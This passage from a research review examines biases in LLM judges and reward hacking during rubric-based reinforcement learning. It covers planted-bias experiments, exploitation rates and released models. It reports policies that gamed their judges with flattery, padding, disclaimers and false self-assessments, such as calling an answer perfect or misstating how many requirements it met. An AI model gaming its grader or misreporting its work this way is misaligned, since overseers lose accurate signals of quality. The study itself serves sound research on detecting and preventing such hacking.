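Judges differ in whether they favor or penalize hedged answers. Hedging led Llama-3-8B to reject answers it would otherwise have accepted in almost half the cases, and GPT-4o in about a fifth. GPT-4-turbo accepted slightly more hedged answers than plain ones. It was also slightly more likely to accept a wrong answer when it was hedged, whereas GPT-4o was less likely to.

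Nine people judged 100 of the answers, with three people assigned to each version. Their accuracy was 87.3% for the plain and the confident versions and 87.0% for the hedged ones, so hedging barely affected their accuracy.

Some of the hedges were strong. One answer began "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" before giving a name, which a judge could reasonably treat as declining to answer. The hedges were also unrelated to how reliable each answer was, so the experiment doesn't show how judges treat hedges on answers that are actually uncertain. All five judges are from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the penalty may have changed since.

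The effect can still reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as judge, GPT-4o's answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers alone. Tentative wording can matter outside factual questions too. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave a score of 1 to a job applicant who said of feedback, "I try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow". The judge's stated reason was a lack of detail, which is fair for so short an answer, so this example is only suggestive.

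A hedge such as "I think the dose is 400 mg" expresses doubt about a claim, while a disclaimer such as "see a doctor if the pain gets worse" gives advice and can accompany a confident claim. A rubric can include this kind of advice as a criterion, as HealthBench's neck-pain rubric does. Training with a rubric like this and a judge like GPT-4o could therefore reward a policy for stating claims without doubt and adding a warning at the end, even when those claims are uncertain.

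### A judge's own style and the explanations it gives

Several researchers have reported that judges prefer text from their own model family. This is harder to establish than a preference for bullets, because two models' answers to the same question differ in content as well as style, and a judge might prefer its own family's answer because it is better. Soumik compared answers by Gemini and Claude and found that preferences varied and didn't consistently favor the judge's own family. The evidence that judges generally prefer their own style is weaker than the evidence on formatting.

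In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) controlled for content by keeping the answers fixed and changing only a label. They had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash judge 100 pairs of explanatory answers and 100 pairs of short stories. They used a sentence in the prompt to label each text as coming from a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source, or as dating from 1950 or 2025.

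On the explanatory answers, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. Preferring newer answers is partly reasonable for factual questions, since an answer from 1950 may be out of date. Labeling one answer "expert" and the other "unknown" shifted GPT-4o's choices by 18 points. On stories, Gemini-2.5-Flash chose the first text 83% of the time when it was labeled "human" and the other "language model", and 61% after the swap. Many of the other shifts were only 3 to 7 verdicts out of 100, which is too few to rely on.

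The judges also had to give a reason for each verdict. Marioriyad and colleagues found no reasons that mentioned the label in any condition. The judges wrote about clarity, fluency or completeness instead. The prompt listed the verdict before the reason, so the reason could easily be a justification after the fact.

This limits the common practice of checking a training judge by reading a sample of its explanations. A developer might read "the answer is clear and well organised" and conclude that the judge is rewarding the right things, when a heading caused the verdict. Comparing verdicts on the same answer with and without the heading would reveal the bias, which reading explanations probably wouldn't.

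### Features that people also prefer

Judges learned their preferences partly from people, so a test needs a standard other than assuming that the answer without the feature is better. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the data used to train their reward models. When only one of the two answers had list formatting, people chose the one with the list 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Training on such choices is likely to teach a model to associate lists with quality, and may teach it to associate jargon with quality too.

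In ordinary data, however, an answer with a list may be preferred because its writer also organised the content better. The rewritten pairs remove most of this link between a feature and better content. On those pairs, having more of a feature such as padding, jargon or flattery had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preference and +0.36 with the preference of a strong reward model. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs.

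Length is the most plausibly useful of these surface features. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes a study that split a judge's preference into a part that depends on the amount of information in the answer and a part that doesn't depend on length. The study attributed the success of longer answers mainly to their additional information. Soumik's results for complete and truncated answers fit this, but the padded pairs show that some judges also reward length that adds no information.

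Agreement with people isn't proof of quality either. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites research showing that a confident tone raises people's trust in an answer even when the answer is wrong, and that hedging lowers it. The human judges who were unaffected by hedges had a reference answer to check against, which someone asking a chatbot about a medicine usually lacks. A judge that matched human preferences perfectly would still reward misplaced confidence, and comparing its choices with those preferences would not reveal the problem.

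### Newer judges and the effect of a rubric

Newer and larger judges are less biased on most of these measures, with exceptions. GPT-3.5-Turbo is by far the most easily misled of the seven models in the table above. Zhou and colleagues credit reasoning for part of the improvement, but Kimi-K2-Instruct, which they don't class as a reasoning model, did about as well as the best reasoning models. Qwen3-8B is less biased than the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four of the five features, but somewhat more biased on length. Gemini 2.5 Pro favours markdown much more than the older GPT-4o does. In Norman and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 favoured one position in the prompt more than GPT-4o did.

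It is unclear whether a rubric reduces these biases. Soumik gave judges a general rubric with five criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning), each scored from 1 to 5, and still asked for an overall verdict. On MT-Bench, the rubric changed judges' agreement with people by −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points. On LLMBar, where the worse answer has superficially attractive features, it lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 66.5% to 58.5% and made little difference to the other judges.

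Asking the judge to reason step by step had a larger effect on formatting, reducing the markdown score from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Combining that instruction with the rubric, and asking for a verdict with the answers in both orders, raised the scores to +0.74 and +0.73. Both judges still strongly preferred markdown under every prompt.

Formatting can easily affect the score on a criterion such as "clarity". It is less able to affect scores on the prompt-specific criteria used in training, because a judge is unlikely to credit an answer with a dose of 150 milliequivalents if the answer doesn't state it, even if it is neatly formatted. Gunjal and colleagues measured gains in accuracy with specific rubrics, which supports this, but they didn't vary the form of the answers separately. The experiment with hedges shows that wording can still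 influence a judge that has a reference answer and only a yes-or-no question to decide.

### Questions the judge cannot answer

Some wrong verdicts have nothing to do with style. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 because it misses the mistake, which they classify as an error of knowledge or reasoning. *Do Before You Judge* found that models that answer better also tend to judge better, so such errors should be common on questions the judge can't answer itself.

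Norman and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 67.6% of the time on JudgeBench, a set of 350 comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so 95.6% of the time. Guessing would give about 50%. The two models were much closer on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, scoring 80.9% and 84.8%. A developer who compared them on preferences alone could conclude that the cheaper model was nearly as good a judge.

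Errors of knowledge can also give surface features more influence. If a judge can't distinguish a valid proof from an invalid one, a small preference for tidy formatting may decide the verdict. But better knowledge alone doesn't remove this bias. Two reward models in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark each ranked about 83% of the original pairs correctly, but changes in surface features flipped 11.4% of one model's correct verdicts and 23.3% of the other's.

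## Evidence from training experiments: what policies learn from their judge

Tests on fixed answers don't show which rewarded features a policy learns to produce, how soon it learns them, or what gets worse as a result. Ordinary training runs can't easily answer these questions either, because nobody knows the true quality of the answers and the judge has many biases at once. Wang and colleagues avoided much of this problem by introducing a single bias of known size.

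### A planted bias

CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL) has two judges, both based on Qwen3.5-27B. One scores each answer against its rubric, which gives the *clean score*. The other checks for a single feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds it. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trains with GRPO on the sum of the clean score and the bonus, so the researchers know how much of each reward came from the added bias. The rubric judge presumably has its own biases. When two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, its scores differed from theirs by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

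Wang and colleagues planted four features: specific words, warm closing phrases such as blessings, self-praise, and a rigid three-part layout. They tested each one on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of detailed instructions. On VerInstruct, the specific words were "empower" and related words. On HealthBench, the judge rewarded closings such as "feel free to ask". A self-praising answer might end by saying that it meets every requirement.

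In six of the eight runs, the policy adopted the rewarded feature. The exceptions were the runs that rewarded warm closings on VerInstruct and the three-part layout on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare in the policy's answers on those datasets for training to reinforce them before the run ended. This fits the theory, in which a feature that the starting policy never produces can't spread.

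A bonus of 0.5 is half the range of the clean score and ten times the 0.05 used in the worked examples on theory. CHERRL is therefore good for studying how hacking develops, but not for estimating how often ordinary judges cause it.

### Dating the onset

Wang and colleagues use two measurements to decide when hacking begins. One is the average difference between the total score and the clean score. Because the bonus is always 0.5, a difference of 0.10 means that a fifth of the answers earned it. The other is the share of top-scoring answers in which a text-matching rule finds the feature. The onset is the first step at which both measurements, smoothed over five steps, reach their thresholds. They tried three thresholds for the difference (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the share (15% to 30%), and chose the step that came up most often among the 12 combinations.

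| Dataset | Planted feature | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 combinations | Early odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Set words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Three-part layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| HealthBench | Warm closings | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Set words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |

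This definition identifies when the feature spread. It doesn't require the clean score to fall, so any damage must be shown separately. In the four runs with set words or self-praise, the clean score leveled off or fell after the onset while the total score kept rising.

The odds ratio in the last column measures how closely a feature was associated with success during the first 60 steps, before any of the onsets. An answer counts as a success if its clean score is above 0.5. With F for the feature and S for success,

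$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{P(F\mid S)\,/\,(1-P(F\mid S))}{P(F\mid \text{not } S)\,/\,(1-P(F\mid \text{not } S))}$$

A ratio of 1 means no association. At 0.53, if 10% of unsuccessful answers praise themselves, only 5.6% of successful ones do.

Within each dataset, policies learned the features with higher ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it tends to accompany, whereas the reward for quality discourages a feature that tends to accompany poor answers, so the policy takes longer to learn that the feature earns a bonus.

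Six runs are limited evidence for such a pattern, and the researchers' additional runs fit it less well than they claim. With a bonus of 0.3, the layout on VerInstruct had a higher odds ratio than the set words on HealthBench (0.88 against 0.79), but its onset came much later, at step 316 rather than 133. The same happened with a bonus of 1.0. Early association with success may affect the timing, but other differences between features and datasets clearly matter too.

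### Easy and difficult habits

Once hacking began, the frequency of most features rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the three-part layout on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers.

To find out why, the researchers asked the untrained Qwen3-4B to produce each feature 300 times. It succeeded every time with the set words, 98.7% of the time with warm closings and 95% with self-praise, but only 66% of the time with the layout. A policy that often gets the layout wrong earns the bonus less often. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only one slow feature.

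Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 barely changed when the layout reached 20% of answers (step 169 instead of 171), but the set words on HealthBench reached that share at step 80 instead of 139. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation may partly explain why the larger bonus didn't have more effect, because it cancels the size of a bonus when answers are otherwise equal. Even 0.3 is a large bonus, so the results may not extend to the small biases of an ordinary judge.

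The layout spread slowly, but other kinds of formatting may not. The planted layout required organizing the whole response into exactly three labelled or numbered sections. Chat models already write bullet points and bold headings easily, so those habits probably spread more like the warm closings than like the layout.

### What the policies lost

The next table compares the policies on benchmarks. IFBench uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions, while Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare answers.

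| Planted feature | IFBench, after VerInstruct training | Arena-Hard, after VerInstruct training | HealthBench, after HealthBench training | Arena-Hard, after HealthBench training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 31.7 | 10.3 | 42.8 | 10.3 |
| None | 33.3 | 8.5 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| Set words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 36.1 | 8.5 |
| Three-part layout | 27.3 | 7.0 | – | – |
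| Warm closings | – | – | 43.2 | 10.7 |

On IFBench, all three policies trained with a planted bias scored lower than the untrained model. This is the best evidence of real damage, because IFBench is scored without a judge. On HealthBench, rewarding set words or warm closings removed most of the policy's expected gain, but it still scored slightly higher than before training. Rewarding self-praise did the most harm on both datasets.

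On Arena-Hard, the self-praising policy from the VerInstruct run scored 10.5, slightly above the untrained model and two points above the policy trained without a planted bias, even though it was the worst of them all on IFBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that the habits it learned also lead the model that compares the answers to rate it higher. With one run per setting, the two-point difference could be chance, but the Arena-Hard scores didn't show the loss that appeared on the programmatic test.

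The researchers also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training log. It can read the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the clean scores. It compared early answers with late ones, then narrowed down the step at which a habit appeared. Its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average, and a search cost about five cents. Simpler monitors, which examined one step at a time, missed three of the six cases. Finding one planted habit is presumably easier than separating the many that an ordinary judge might encourage.

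### Ordinary judges, checked by stronger ones

Without a planted bias, researchers need another standard for comparison. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a panel of three reference judges: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained on medical or scientific questions with rubrics from RubricHub. Two runs used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, and two used gpt-oss-120B.

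Before training, the researchers compared both judges' verdicts on the policy's answers with the panel's majority verdicts. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9% of the medical criteria and 75.8% of the scientific ones, while gpt-oss-120B agreed on 92.1% in each field. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors favoured the policy. In 10.3% of its medical verdicts and 19.8% of its scientific ones, it passed a criterion that the panel rejected.

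The paper then measures how much of the credit that a policy gains during training is undeserved. At checkpoints 25 steps apart, the researchers look for criteria that the training judge passes now but didn't pass at the previous checkpoint. The *exploitation rate* is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

$$E_t = \frac{\sum_j w_j N_{j,t} R_{j,t}}{\sum_j w_j N_{j,t}}$$

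The sums run over every criterion j of every test prompt, and w_j is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge has newly passed the criterion and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if every panel member rejects it and 0 otherwise. If the newly passed criteria are worth 50 points and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 20 of those points, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
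|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, almost two thirds of the new credit was for criteria that no panel member considered met. Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, received higher scores from the panel, but their exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

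Part of this rise could be due to chance, because some verdicts change randomly from one checkpoint to the next, and these changes make up more of the new credit once a policy stops improving. The diverging scores are stronger evidence. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising.

The researchers graded HealthBench responses with GPT-4.1 and saw the same pattern. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4 to 29.3 at step 200, then fell to 27.7, losing about a fifth of its gain. When gpt-oss-120B was the training judge, the score reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6. Training with the weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, therefore still improved the policy, but by less.

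The panel can also be wrong. The researchers compared its members with medical and scientific experts on a separate set of answers. The panel members had macro-F1 scores of 79 to 81 out of 100, gpt-oss-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. By this measure, the panel was no better than the strong training judge, so an unknown part of the 15% to 28% may come from the panel's own mistakes. The difference between the two training judges is better supported, although it rests on one run per setting because each run took about a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

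### How answers earn undeserved credit

Consider a criterion that requires an answer to state that blood plasma increases more than red cells during pregnancy and so dilutes the blood. A judge can wrongly pass an answer in three ways:

- **Partial fulfilment.** The answer mentions the increase in plasma but not the dilution.
- **Reading in what is missing.** The answer says that anaemia is common in pregnancy, and the judge supplies the reason itself.
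- **Loose matching.** The answer discusses changes in the blood during pregnancy without making the required claim.

The paper attributes 36.0% of 53,447 undeserved passes to partial fulfilment, 34.6% to reading in and 29.4% to loose matching. GPT-5.4 described the errors and a smaller model sorted them, so the exact shares are uncertain. These shares hardly changed during training and were nearly the same for both training judges, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many errors as the other judge.

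All these errors favour answers that touch on a subject without being exact about it. The policy can earn points by mentioning more topics, without having to find an obscure flaw in the judge. The judge's instructions already required an answer to satisfy every part of a criterion, but that alone didn't stop the judge from crediting partial fulfilment.

### A stopping signal without a judge

Having three frontier models check every criterion is expensive. The researchers therefore tested a signal that they could compute from the policy alone, the *self-internalization gap*. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric C included in the prompt. The gap compares the probability of those answers with and without the rubric:

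$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\left[\frac{\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi(y\mid x, C)}{|y|}\right]$$

Here y is an answer to prompt x, |y| is its length in tokens, and π gives the policy's probabilities. The gap is normally negative because the policy wrote the answers with the rubric in its prompt. As the gap approaches zero, the policy's answers without the rubric become more like its answers with it.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the end, so it didn't show when the panel's score began to fall. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the gap's peak would have left the panel's score at most 0.13% below its own peak for all three policy sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's peak. The difference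 is small because the panel's score didn't fall far.

Putting the rubric in the prompt had a much larger effect than training. The untrained policy scored 0.75 on the medical questions when it had the rubric, about twice what any version trained with GPT-4o-mini scored without it. Many criteria state a fact that the answer should include, so a policy that sees the rubric has partly been given the answers.

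### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Even an accurate judge can only apply the rubric it receives, so higher rubric scores may not mean better answers. To test this, the researchers had the panel of three models compare the untrained policy with the one trained on medical questions with gpt-oss-120B as the judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it saw the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it didn't.

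For the comparison without rubrics, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

All three panel members separately reported that only completeness improved, while correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality fell. The overall rating fell further when the training judge was weaker. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.31 with gpt-oss-120B. After medical training with GPT-4o-mini, it fell by about 2.3 points.

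These ratings depend on the panel's prompt, which instructed it to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it isn't neutral. The correctness scale also counts errors, with five or more receiving the lowest rating, so a longer answer can score worse even if the same proportion of its claims is true. No people took part in this comparison, and they might have minded the extra length less.

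The pattern was weaker on HealthBench's prompts and physician-written rubrics. Among prompts where neither comparison was a tie, a majority of the panel preferred the trained policy on 68% when judging with the rubric, and the untrained policy on 57% when judging without it. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points, and safety was practically unchanged. The two ways of judging therefore conflict in both tests, but how much they conflict depends heavily on the questions and rubrics.

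### Why the rubrics paid for longer answers

To look for an explanation in what the rubrics reward, the researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. The table shows how much of each category's weight the answers earned before and after training with gpt-oss-120B.

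| What the criterion requires | Share of all weight | Earned before | Earned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A certain style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of specified faults | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Absence of factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

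Disclaimers improved the most. A sentence advising the reader to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer, and a policy can add it without learning any medicine. Mentioning a topic improved more than listing items, which improved more than making a specific statement. This is roughly what we would expect from a weighted sum, since training favours the points that are easiest to earn. The panel's safety rating fell slightly despite the additional disclaimers.

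If a policy adds two correct claims that satisfy rubric criteria and one false claim, the correct claims earn points, but the false one loses points only if a criterion covers it. A rubric can include a general criterion against factual errors, but an answer can fail it only once, so further errors carry no penalty. The untrained policy earned only 36.2% of the weight for avoiding factual errors, so in most cases it had no such points left to lose. Adding many plausible claims is therefore likely to raise its score, even if some are false.

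The policy's answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. The researchers followed the same prompts through eight checkpoints and subtracted each prompt's average, so that differences in prompt difficulty wouldn't distort the comparison. Success on presence-based criteria correlated with length at 0.53, while success on absence-based criteria had practically no correlation with length.

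Success on presence-based criteria also correlated with the number of claims (0.44) and the number of incorrect claims (0.20), but not with the proportion of incorrect claims (−0.01). The longer answers therefore seem to contain more errors mainly because they make more claims.

These correlations can't establish that the rubrics caused the growth. Length and rubric scores both rise during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. A direct test, which the paper suggests for future work, would train one policy with the original weights and another with more weight on absence-based criteria. The explanation is still a strong candidate because the formula rewards additions and the largest gains came where additions are easiest. The training judge also contributes. In medical runs with the same rubrics, answers grew to 4.1 times their original length with GPT-4o-mini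 as the judge and 2.8 times with gpt-oss-120B.

### What carries over to new questions

A judge's mistakes matter most if they change how the policy answers questions it never saw in training. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied whether this happens in 814 training runs. Their policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, learned to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". The experiments used no rubrics and the answers were only a few words long, so the setting was much simpler than essay writing or medical advice.

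Training on verdicts about single answers had little effect beyond the training questions. On those questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the policy trained on its verdicts 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, which suggests that the policy had learned what that judge would accept. On new questions, the difference was only 3 points. Yue and Vance also tried a grader that accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions but 35% to 36% of those to new questions, about the rate expected by chance.

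Training on correct verdicts generalized just as poorly to new questions. A policy trained with the answer key was no better at choosing which new questions to answer than an untrained policy that sampled 32 answers and abstained when they disagreed. The same was true with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. The grader's knowledge added about one correct answer per hundred new questions. This is understandable, because learning one fact, such as the capital of Australia, doesn't help a policy recall an unrelated one, such as the capital of Bolivia.

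### Twelve rejected answers

Judges' doubts about a whole kind of question carried over to policies much more strongly. Yue and Vance noticed that their judges were unsure about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia. To teach policies to abstain, they accepted only answers that a judge considered almost certainly right. One judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because the cutoff was 98%.

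The 750 training questions included 12 about former states that Llama answered correctly. The judge rejected 11 of those answers. On questions about former states that were not in the training set, the trained Llama refused to name 98% of the capitals it had known before training, but it still named almost all the capitals of present-day countries.

To confirm the cause, the researchers replaced the judge with fixed verdicts and changed only those for the 12 answers.

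| Rejected, out of 12 | Former capitals Llama refused | Former capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure averages only two runs, but the effect is too large for that to matter much. It also appeared with a more lenient grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key. With that grader, rejecting the 12 answers raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%. Policies trained with the strict judges still knew the capitals, since they correctly answered 90% to 95% of the questions they had refused when they were prevented from writing "I don't know".

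The policies also exaggerated differences between topics in how often their judges rejected correct answers. A strict judge based on OLMo-2 rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day countries. The policy trained with it refused to answer 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day countries.

A majority vote of five judges didn't help. The vote was better than any single judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, but voting only removes errors that judges make independently, and most of the five shared a bias against answers about former states. At the same strictness, the vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 training answers, and the resulting policies refused to give 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former capitals they could previously name. The researchers did not train with a more lenient vote, which rejected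 only two to four of the 12 answers and might have done less harm.

Agreement among the policy's own samples was a better guide. Yue and Vance rewarded an answer if at least 20 of 32 samples from the untrained policy agreed on it, and otherwise rewarded only "I don't know". On new questions, policies trained this way earned almost the same average reward as those trained with the answer key. They said "I don't know" for only about a tenth of the former capitals they had known. The method requires samples that can match word for word, so it can't be used for open-ended tasks such as essays.

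### Habits of form

The form of an answer also carries over to new questions, because a policy can use the same form for any question. Yue and Vance tested this with a grader that followed the answer key but also accepted most wrong answers of five words or more. In all eight runs, the policy learned to give longer answers to new questions too. To compare kinds of error, they divided each effect on new questions by the corresponding effect on training questions.

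| What the grader got wrong | Share of the effect that carried over |
|---|---|
| Accepted an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 1% |
| Accepted wrong answers that other judges rejected | 9% |
| Accepted long wrong answers | 67% |
| Rejected right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

This supports the theoretical argument that a judge's random errors largely cancel out, while its preference for a feature accumulates. The experiments tested only length, but bullet points and disclaimers can also be added to almost any answer, so they should carry over too.

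The change in form can also be useful. When Llama trained with the OLMo-2 judge, its answers on one dataset grew to about twice their length and became full sentences. It then correctly answered about a third of the questions that it attempted and had previously got wrong, compared with 12% after training with the answer key. The researchers read 14 of these answers. Most simply corrected a date or place, while a few had benefited from generous marking.

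A fairly strong KL penalty kept most of these policies close to their starting point. Without one, the form of an answer can completely displace its content. In one of three such runs, a Granite model answered 590 of 718 new questions with the same invented sentence, which its judge accepted.

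## Evidence from released models and developers' reports

Most policies in training experiments are small, and researchers often choose the rewards to make an effect visible. Released models and their developers' reports can show whether the same behaviors appear in models that people use every day, but they provide much less evidence about the causes.

A chat model's style has several possible sources. The model brings habits from the web text it first learned from. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then trains ChatGPT's models to imitate answers written by people or existing models, and afterwards applies reinforcement learning with rewards that include correctness, helpfulness, safety and users' approval. Outsiders see only the finished model. The developer can examine each reward separately, but it also decides what to publish and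 has little reason to publicise a fault that nobody has noticed.

### Comforting phrases and compliments

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) gives an early account. One of its aims was to have a model explain its objections to harmful requests, because models trained to be harmless tended to be evasive. With too much training, however, its models produced boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

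The phrase resembles the safety disclaimers that spread in later experiments with medical rubrics. It fits many conversations, and a judge choosing the less harmful answer would probably not penalize it. But the reward came from a preference model trained on the judge's choices, so either those choices or what the preference model learned from them could be at fault.

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), from the Chinese company Ant Group and Zhejiang University, report a similar problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They trained the chat model Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 prompts, with rubrics drawn from a bank of more than 10,000. In early runs that covered only a few skills, the reward sometimes rose sharply even though the answers did not really improve.

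The researchers examined answers with unusually high rewards and found two recurring patterns. The model opened with a compliment, such as "This is a great question," or praised its own answer, for example in a closing note that called it well structured and comprehensive. Creative and empathetic tasks were especially vulnerable to this. The rubric for those tasks covers whether an answer establishes a "genuine and empathetic connection" with the user, and a compliment could plausibly raise that score.

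Huang and colleagues don't report how often either habit appeared or how many points it earned. Their search was also suited to finding habits that raise the reward suddenly. It could easily miss a small, steady bonus for bullet points, which would not produce unusually high scores.

Huang and colleagues later gave a score of zero to any answer with either habit, and released the resulting model. Its average on seven tests of writing, emotional understanding and instruction following rose from 65.3 to 70.5. Its score on IFEval, which a program grades, fell from 83.6 to 81.7. The model also improved on competition mathematics but lost about four points on a coding test, although the paper describes its general abilities as preserved. The researchers acknowledge that standard benchmarks didn't consistently match the human ratings they collected.

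One of their sample answers shows how hard it is to specify a style. The rubric asked for a plain narrative with short sentences, restrained emotion and no clichés. When asked "When in your life have you felt the most alive?", the original model replied that it had no personal moments and offered to help the user think about their own. The trained model described a solo trek through the Swiss Alps, where it wrote that "My body was a symphony of ache" and that snowflakes "danced like tiny stars".

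This answer is ornate and describes a trek that never happened, though Huang and colleagues present the new style as more human and less "AI-like". The rubric rewards answers that feel authentic but has no criterion for whether they are true. One sample can't show how the model usually writes, but the researchers chose this one to illustrate their success.

### Answers that assess themselves

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta, to follow long lists of instructions. The reward was 1 if the judge passed every criterion and 0 otherwise. An answer that met nine of ten criteria earned nothing unless the judge wrongly passed the tenth.

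In early experiments, the policy's answers began to include claims such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" He and colleagues found that the problem was worse when the judge was an ordinary copy of Maverick than when it was a copy trained on human verdicts. On a test set, the ordinary copy had an F1 score of 0.515 for agreement with human labels, compared with 0.728 for the trained copy.

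Their examples show how badly this can damage an answer. One prompt asked for an invitation to a child's dragon-themed birthday party that used only five exclamation points. The policy trained with the ordinary judge wrote an invitation, counted its exclamation points, and rewrote it several times. It was still revising when the sample ended. The policy trained with the better judge wrote a single clean invitation.

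Yet the invitation without the self-assessment contains ten exclamation points, twice the limit. In this example, training with the better judge removed the self-assessment but did not get the policy to follow the limit.

Another prompt asked for number jokes for a kindergarten class, about half of them involving fruits or vegetables. He and colleagues had by then added two criteria against such behaviour, and they compared answers from policies trained with and without them. Without the criteria, the policy's answer included a note after each joke on the requirements it met, followed by a claim that about half the jokes discussed fruits and vegetables, although four of the five did.

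A parent sending out invitations doesn't need a count of exclamation points. But the judge reads such text alongside the list of requirements, and a confident statement that the answer meets them might influence its verdict. Changing the judge also changed the behaviour, at least in the published samples. The judge therefore explains self-assessment much better than it explains habits that readers may also like, such as using lists. He et al. describe the effect only qualitatively, so its frequency is unknown.

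The training was still useful overall. The share of answers that met every criterion on the AdvancedIF benchmark rose from 51.4% to 58.1%, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. The IFEval score barely changed, from 89.9 to 90.0, but it was already high.

In 2026, *OPD Before RL* found the same habit in a policy trained on RubricHub prompts. The researchers searched for phrases in which an answer claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. The judge could score such answers highly, and those in the analysis had an original rubric score of 0.83 out of 1. The habit has appeared with different policies and datasets, but the published evidence comes from training runs, where developers look for it, not from conversations with users.

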